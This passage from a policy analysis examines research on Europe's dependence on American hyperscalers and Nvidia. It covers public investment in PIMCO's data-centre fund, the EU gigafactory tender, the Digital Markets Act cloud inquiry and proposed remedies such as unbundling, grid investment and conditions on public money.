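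Two days later Apto, the company that PIMCO set up to build and run the fund's data centres, announced a 300 MW campus at Lacchiarella, near Milan, which would be Italy's largest. Saari and Wu put the planned investment at €3.4 billion, but *Apto*, an entry in Baxtel's data-centre directory, lists it as €3 billion, or $3.4 billion, so they may have put a euro sign on a dollar figure. On either figure, the campus would cost about as much per megawatt as a conventional data centre and about a fifth as much as an AI site. Apto is therefore either planning a conventional site or expecting the tenant to supply its own chips.

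Apto hasn't named a tenant. Saari and Wu infer that it will be an American hyperscaler, for two reasons. A project of this size often needs a tenant to sign up before it can get money from such a fund, and they know of no European company big enough to be that tenant. Even Deutsche Telekom's AI cloud for manufacturers, which pools demand from many companies, involves only a third as much investment. Apto also advertises that it specialises in building data centres to hyperscalers' specifications, and other customers can't easily take over a site like that.

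They consider three other explanations and find them all unlikely. One is that the public investment and the Lacchiarella announcement came so close together by coincidence. This is more plausible than they allow. The EIF said in its announcement that the fund had already invested in a Milan site, and EIF's *Environmental and Social Data Sheet* (2024) shows that it was appraising the fund fourteen months earlier. Even if the timing was a coincidence, the EIF could have known what kind of customer it was helping to serve, because PIMCO (2023) had already disclosed in December 2023 that the fund would "primarily" build for hyperscale tenants.

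Apto probably finds customers before it builds. The trade magazine IPE Real Assets reported in 2025, citing a document for a Californian pension fund, that PIMCO's fund was expected to develop sites only after signing a lease, typically for 10 to 25 years. It is unclear whether Lacchiarella has a tenant yet, since Baxtel still listed the site in mid-2026 as planned, for 2028.

Apto could still use a general design that suits several tenants. PIMCO's disclosure also allows for colocation sites, and the plans for Lacchiarella include up to five separate data centres. But the fund's manager, Kirill Zavodov, told Cavestri in *Pimco, Europe's data centre fund approaches 2 billion* that a tenant now takes a whole building or campus, and that developers have to work with hyperscalers at every stage. Apto's chief executive called the company "a promise to partner with the world's largest hyperscalers"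 in Data Center Dynamics' *Real estate investor Pimco launches new European hyperscale provider Apto*. Even if Lacchiarella has several tenants, they might all be hyperscalers.

The EIF, CDP and Apto did not answer Saari and Wu's questions about the tenant or how the €200 million was connected to the site. After Saari and Wu had finished writing, the EIF sent them what they call "limited information", which Saari and Kaltheuner discussed in issue 16 of their newsletter. The study mentions the EIF's reply only in a footnote, without describing what it contained.

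PIMCO's documents therefore show that public money went into a fund that builds mainly for hyperscalers. The inference that one of them will rent Lacchiarella is well founded but unconfirmed. The €200 million of public money was about a ninth of the €1.8 billion the fund raised, and the fund's target was only €750 million, so it would probably have gone ahead without the EIF and CDP. That makes it harder to blame them for the site, but also harder to see how their investment helped Europe's independence. As Saari and Wu acknowledge, steady rent from a hyperscaler could at least help the EIF pay for other projects.

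### Hyperscalers as gigafactory customers

The Commission's 2026 tender for the gigafactories expressly allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers, the large customers whose commitments make a site financeable. According to Open Future, the EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying towards its construction. The EU's share can be worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the member states taking part must at least match it. If they match it exactly, public purchases cover at most 34% of that cost. The operator has to earn the rest, plus the cost of running the site, from other customers.

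AI gigafactories may struggle to find enough customers in Europe. In their policy brief for Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built For Purpose?*, Hess and Sieker argue that the gigafactory programme should give more weight to demand, and the experts at Saari's roundtable saw little interest in such sites from European industry. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for around 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. That forecast covers all data centres, not just AI sites, but it helps explain why the Commission let the hyperscalers take part.

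The tender requires the company coordinating a gigafactory to be under EU control, and the site and its core technical operations to be in the EU. However, a hyperscaler that rents capacity there can run its own services for its own users, and these services may fall outside the general sovereignty conditions. Safeguards for the infrastructure and checks on end users still apply. A bidder that relies on a few large customers at first must also present a plan, with deadlines, for bringing in a wider range of European customers.

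Saari and Wu found no comparable condition attached to public investment in the PIMCO fund, so the tender is an improvement, though how much of one will depend on the length of the hyperscalers' contracts. If they sign for only a few years, European customers can take over the capacity as their demand grows, but lenders will worry about what happens if they don't. Contracts of 10 to 25 years, which tenants of PIMCO's fund typically sign, would satisfy lenders but might leave little capacity for European customers to take over. Bids for the tender were due by 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to select the first sites in early 2027.

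## The remedies Saari proposes and the obstacles to them

The gigafactory tender at least makes bidders plan for a wider range of European customers. Saari and his co-authors want Europe to go further. But in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, the last part of their series, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) write that they know of no single policy that would solve the problem without causing pain in Europe's tech sector.

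Saari proposes competition remedies that would make it easier for customers to leave the hyperscalers, and industrial policies that would change what Europe builds and buys with public money.

### Making it easier to leave

Saari and Wu propose unbundling, interoperability and a common platform. Unbundling would make companies sell separately what they now sell as a package, so a business could, for example, buy access to a proprietary model without having to use the cloud it comes with. Interoperability means services on different clouds work together, so a company can move its software and data or split them between providers. The platform would connect European customers who need computing with European providers who sell it.

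The European platform is the best explained of the proposals. Small providers now find large customers mainly through the hyperscalers or Nvidia's marketplace, and the platform could offer them another way. It might also help with financing, because a lender may accept a hundred companies that commit together instead of one very large tenant.

Pooling works only if customers can use one provider's chips as easily as another's. Saari and Wu note, in discussing Nvidia's marketplace, that this is hard when the chips come from different manufacturers. The easiest way to run a European platform would be to standardise on Nvidia, which they want to avoid. They also warn that if governments supply the missing demand, public bodies may have to adopt AI just to keep local providers in business. They don't say who would run the platform or whether anyone would have to use it.

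They give even less detail on unbundling and interoperability, though the effect of these remedies depends on it. A rule that lets customers take their data out of Amazon's cloud does little for a customer who wants Claude, which European clouds can't host. Kaltheuner and Saari conceded in June 2026 that switching may sometimes fail even with perfect interoperability. Contracts tie customers to their provider, and customers also want the ready-made services and tools it offers alongside its machines.

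For AI, then, unbundling probably matters more, and it would have to cover the agreements between cloud providers and model makers. A regulator could strike out a contract term that ties a model to one cloud, but it would be much harder to make an American company hand its most valuable model to a German competitor of that cloud.

### The Commission's cloud inquiry

The European Commission may supply some of the missing detail. On 18 November 2025 it opened an investigation into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. The Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. On 25 June 2026 the Commission provisionally concluded that Amazon Web Services and Azure are gatekeepers, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds.

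The European Commission has preliminarily found that AWS and Azure should be designated gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Its reasons included lock-in and high switching costs, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, a Chinese news report. The Commission also found that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when companies choose a cloud, and that much of the growth from AI demand stays within Amazon's and Microsoft's ecosystems. These findings are close to Saari's argument and are useful support for it, because the Commission can demand internal documents, while Saari works mostly from public sources.

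The finding is only preliminary, despite headlines such as Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. Amazon and Microsoft can see the file and reply before the Commission decides. If it confirms the finding, they will have six months to comply, so new duties could not bind them before 2027. Those duties could include unbundling and interoperability, as Telecompaper notes. The inquiry doesn't cover Google, which has its own models and chips as well as a cloud.

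### Electricity before chips

Saari and Wu want public money to go into power generation and grids before it goes into chips. Electricity is what holds up new data centres in Europe's main locations, and a power line keeps its value if demand for AI disappoints, because factories and households can use it too. They cite estimates that data centres use 33–45% of the electricity in Frankfurt and 64–95% in Dublin. (The Dublin range is so wide that it mostly shows how poor the data are.)

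They also want politicians to decide who pays before the data centres are built. Ireland's energy regulator expects household electricity prices to rise by 8–21% over five years, largely because of data centres, while prices for data centres and other large users fall by 14%.

Before paying for more capacity, governments should also find out how well companies use what already exists. Less than 10% of the space in Europe's main data-centre markets was vacant in 2025, yet by one estimate up to two-thirds of the available capacity in the Netherlands is reserved but unused. Both figures may be right, because leased space doesn't count as vacant even if the machines in it are off.

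Investing in grids is probably the safest of these remedies, but also the least targeted. Hyperscalers need grid connections too, and Saari and Wu warn that easier access to land, permits and energy could mainly benefit foreign incumbents. More electricity would make Europe less dependent on those companies only if governments also had a say in who gets connected.

### Would waiting for cheaper chips save 90%?

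Saari and Wu advise buying chips slightly behind the newest once the data centres are built. They expect a flood of chips on the market in the coming years and write, without showing a calculation, that by waiting the EU "could reduce the cost tenfold".

The claim can't be right for the cost of a whole site, given Saari's own figures. An AI site costs about five times as much per megawatt as a conventional one, so even if chips explained the whole difference and became free, the cost would only fall to a fifth of its current level.

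The claim could still hold for the chips alone, but an older chip also has fewer useful years left. The table compares buying a $40,000 chip at launch with buying it two years later, assuming it stays useful for five years from launch. The prices are illustrative.

| Purchase | Price | Useful years left | Cost per useful year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $40,000 | 5 | $8,000 |
| Two years later, price down in line with age | $24,000 | 3 | $8,000 |
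| Two years later, at half price | $20,000 | 3 | $6,667 |
| Two years later, at a tenth of the price | $4,000 | 3 | $1,333 |

Waiting to buy chips saves money only if their price falls faster than their usefulness. That may well happen, given how often Nvidia releases new ones. But even a 90% price cut after two years makes each useful year only six times cheaper, and older chips use more electricity for the same work. A cut that large would probably require a crash in the AI market. That is possible, but chips were scarce in 2026, as Kaltheuner herself pointed out when arguing against the Europe 2031 target.

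European companies that need computing in the meantime will keep renting it from the hyperscalers, a drawback of waiting that the study also leaves out. A more modest version of the advice, to order the chips last, is easier to defend. Grid connections take years, so a public buyer would lose little by the delay.

Saari and Wu cite the planned gigafactories as a warning. They write that the proposed sites aim to rely on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips and will open in 2027–2028, about when operators are expected to retire those chips. But the gigafactories' operators are unlikely to buy H100s in those numbers. The Commission hasn't yet chosen the sites, and Saari and Wu themselves note that Nvidia already has two newer lines, the B200 and the Rubin series, so an operator would have little reason to pay full price for a chip from 2022. The figure may instead express the sites'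 computing power, which analysts often measure by the number of H100s that would match it. An operator that did buy H100s cheaply in 2027 would be following Saari and Wu's own advice.

They also say that taxpayers bear the risk of the equipment becoming obsolete. But unless member states pay more than required, public purchases under the 2026 tender cover at most about a third of the equipment's cost, so the operator and its lenders bear most of that risk.

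### Other chip makers

Buying from several chip makers would let public buyers turn down Nvidia's terms. Saari and Wu see some appetite for this in Europe and mention Groq chips in a Helsinki data centre and the German company Aleph Alpha's use of Cerebras chips. Both chip makers are American, and the study elsewhere lists Groq among the potential competitors that Nvidia has in effect bought.

The Dutch chip designer Axelera AI is a European alternative to Nvidia. It raised €63 million with help from the EU's innovation council and a Dutch state investor, a small fraction of the cost of a single gigafactory. For now, moving away from Nvidia mostly means buying from other American companies, including Google and Amazon. Public buyers would therefore gain bargaining power over Nvidia but remain nearly as dependent on the United States.

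### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) in June 2026. According to Kaltheuner and Saari, it aims to triple Europe's cloud capacity and ensure that a small fraction of public-sector demand goes to European providers. It will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

They object that CADA treats cloud as one generic good. A ministry can move its website to a European provider today, but it can't move an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT. If both count as cloud, public bodies could meet a European quota with websites and file storage and leave their AI where it is. A target for total capacity has a similar weakness, since a data hall leased to Microsoft counts as much as one that Scaleway runs.

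The International Center for Law & Economics has a different objection to the preference for European providers. It argues that excluding providers by nationality reduces Europe's capability. The argument is most convincing for the leading proprietary models, which have no European equal, and least convincing for storage and web hosting, where European companies already compete. The distinction that Kaltheuner and Saari ask for would therefore also answer part of the Center's objection. The EU could prefer European providers where they offer a comparable service and leave the rest of the market open. But such a law would do least to reduce dependence in AI, where it is probably growing fastest.

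### Planning for an unsettled market

By September 2026, Kaltheuner and Saari were placing more emphasis on how uncertain the market's direction is. They want the EU to build the capacity to monitor the market and to prepare for several outcomes, starting with one that customers already seem to be choosing, in which open-weight models are good enough and cheaper, and models become largely interchangeable.

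They describe two versions of this outcome, both of which leave Europe dependent. In the first, the money goes to chipmakers and to whoever runs models most cheaply at scale, currently the hyperscalers. In the second, which they take from the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, the model makers respond by selling business products and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Customers build these so deeply into their work that removing them becomes too expensive.

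*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures of the AI market by whether models become interchangeable and whether entering the market stays expensive. Kaltheuner and Saari's first version resembles Gahntz's "Brent Crude AI", where AI is a standard product like oil but only giant companies can afford to produce it. A more hopeful future is his "Generic AI", where the cost of training and running good models falls sharply and many more companies catch up. European clouds would have a much better chance in that market, and a large public computing programme might be unnecessary.

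On the day Kaltheuner and Saari's article appeared, Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reported a very different plan. A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, a year sooner than *Europe 2031* proposes. If computing stays scarce, this plan will look more prudent than Saari and Wu's advice to wait, but if the market crashes, Europe will own a great deal of hardware that is losing value.

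Nobody can settle that disagreement now, which is a reason to start with measures that help whichever side is right. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that large buyers can influence the outcome by demanding the right to switch providers, and that public purchasing can create demand for open-weight models. These measures cost much less than a gigafactory. They are also urgent, because interoperability rules will achieve less once companies have built their work around one supplier's agents.

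### Conditions on public money

In a collection to which Saari contributed, AI Now Institute (2024) argued that neither small reforms nor large investments in a direction already chosen would serve the public interest. In the lead chapter, Kaltheuner and colleagues warned that without a clear idea of the public interest, government spending might be incoherent or mainly benefit incumbents.

Conditions are one way to prevent this. *What the European Commission’s focus on AI industrial policy means*, published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Greens, argues for tying social and environmental conditions to industrial policy. It also argues that public money suits long-term projects that venture capital tends to avoid, such as public digital infrastructure. A government could ask a data centre's owner to reserve part of the capacity for European customers. Such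 a condition would have connected the public investment in PIMCO's fund much more clearly to Europe's independence.

Saari's article in *Competition & Change* suggests why governments may find it hard to insist. Saari used data on 110 private start-ups and their 826 investors. He began with AI software companies valued at over $10 million at the start of 2024, added others that had raised more than $100 million in one round, and checked the list with people in the industry. He then mapped which investors had backed the same companies, to find the best-connected investors and those that link otherwise separate groups.

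Investors from outside the EU and its close trading partners in EFTA accounted for 52% of the connections, and American investors alone for a third. Only 50 of the 826 investors had funded three or more of the companies. The French network was about four times as dense as the European one, meaning a larger share of the possible links between investors existed. Saari takes this as a sign that the market is regional, though small networks tend to be denser than large ones anyway.

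Some of the most important investors were people Saari calls "patriotic billionaires", who say they invest at least partly for their country's technological independence. His main examples are Xavier Niel in France and Dieter Schwarz, the German owner of Lidl. A representative of Schwarz said there was "no expectation of high returns" from his investment in Aleph Alpha. Saari doesn't claim to know such investors' true motives. Niel and Schwarz would also gain commercially from rules that favour European clouds, since Niel owns the cloud company Scaleway and Schwarz owns another, STACKIT. Patient investment doesn't guarantee independence either. Wealthy Finnish families helped Silo AI grow without venture capital, but the American chip company AMD bought it for $665 million in July 2024.

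### When investors set the terms

Europe wants investors who will wait years for a return and won't sell to American buyers, but there are few. Saari argues that this scarcity gives these investors the leverage behind the "inversion of conditionality", in which they press for changes in the law in return for their money.

The best-known example dates from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A group of investors, including Blackstone, KKR and the American venture firm General Catalyst, pledged €150 billion over five years for European AI. The Commission added €50 billion and announced a total of €200 billion. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future points out that the investors made their pledge conditional on simpler rules, including a "competition-driven AI framework". Saari reports that chief executives from the initiative then discussed "drastically simplified" regulation with the Commission's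 president and national leaders. Members of the group later urged the EU in an open letter to postpone parts of its AI Act.

This shows that investors asked for conditions, but not that their money was the reason they got them. Others were also pressing for deregulation, as Mügge and Saari described the same month. The pledge also fits only part of Saari's theory. Schwarz took part, but so did Blackstone and KKR, which are global investment firms rather than patriotic billionaires.

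Warso also doubts that the €150 billion was new money. Venture investment in European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, and she asks whether the capital would have come anyway. If so, the investors' threat to stay away gave them less leverage than Saari suggests, and the Commission could have asked for more in return. The pledge is worth €30 billion a year, well above the venture investment of 2025, but much of it could go into data centres, which the venture figures probably leave out.

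Saari's data can't settle the question either. He counted connections between investors without weighting them by the size of the investment. His sample also consists of companies that make models and applications. He notes that chips and data centres have different financiers, and that private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds play a large part in funding them. The article is therefore better evidence of who is well connected in European AI than of who could stop a data centre from being built.

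A government with its own investment bank should be in a stronger position, but having the money doesn't ensure that the government asks for much in return. France's Bpifrance was central to the French network in Saari's data, and Germany has announced a similar €12 billion plan. But French critics complain that the state takes on the risk of speculative investments without clear benefits for taxpayers.

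Governments may have more leverage over data centres through electricity than through money. An investor can find capital elsewhere, but a company that wants to serve customers around Frankfurt or Dublin needs a grid connection there, and these are scarce. A government could grant connections only to companies that reserve some capacity for European customers. This would work less well for training sites, which companies can more easily build in another country.
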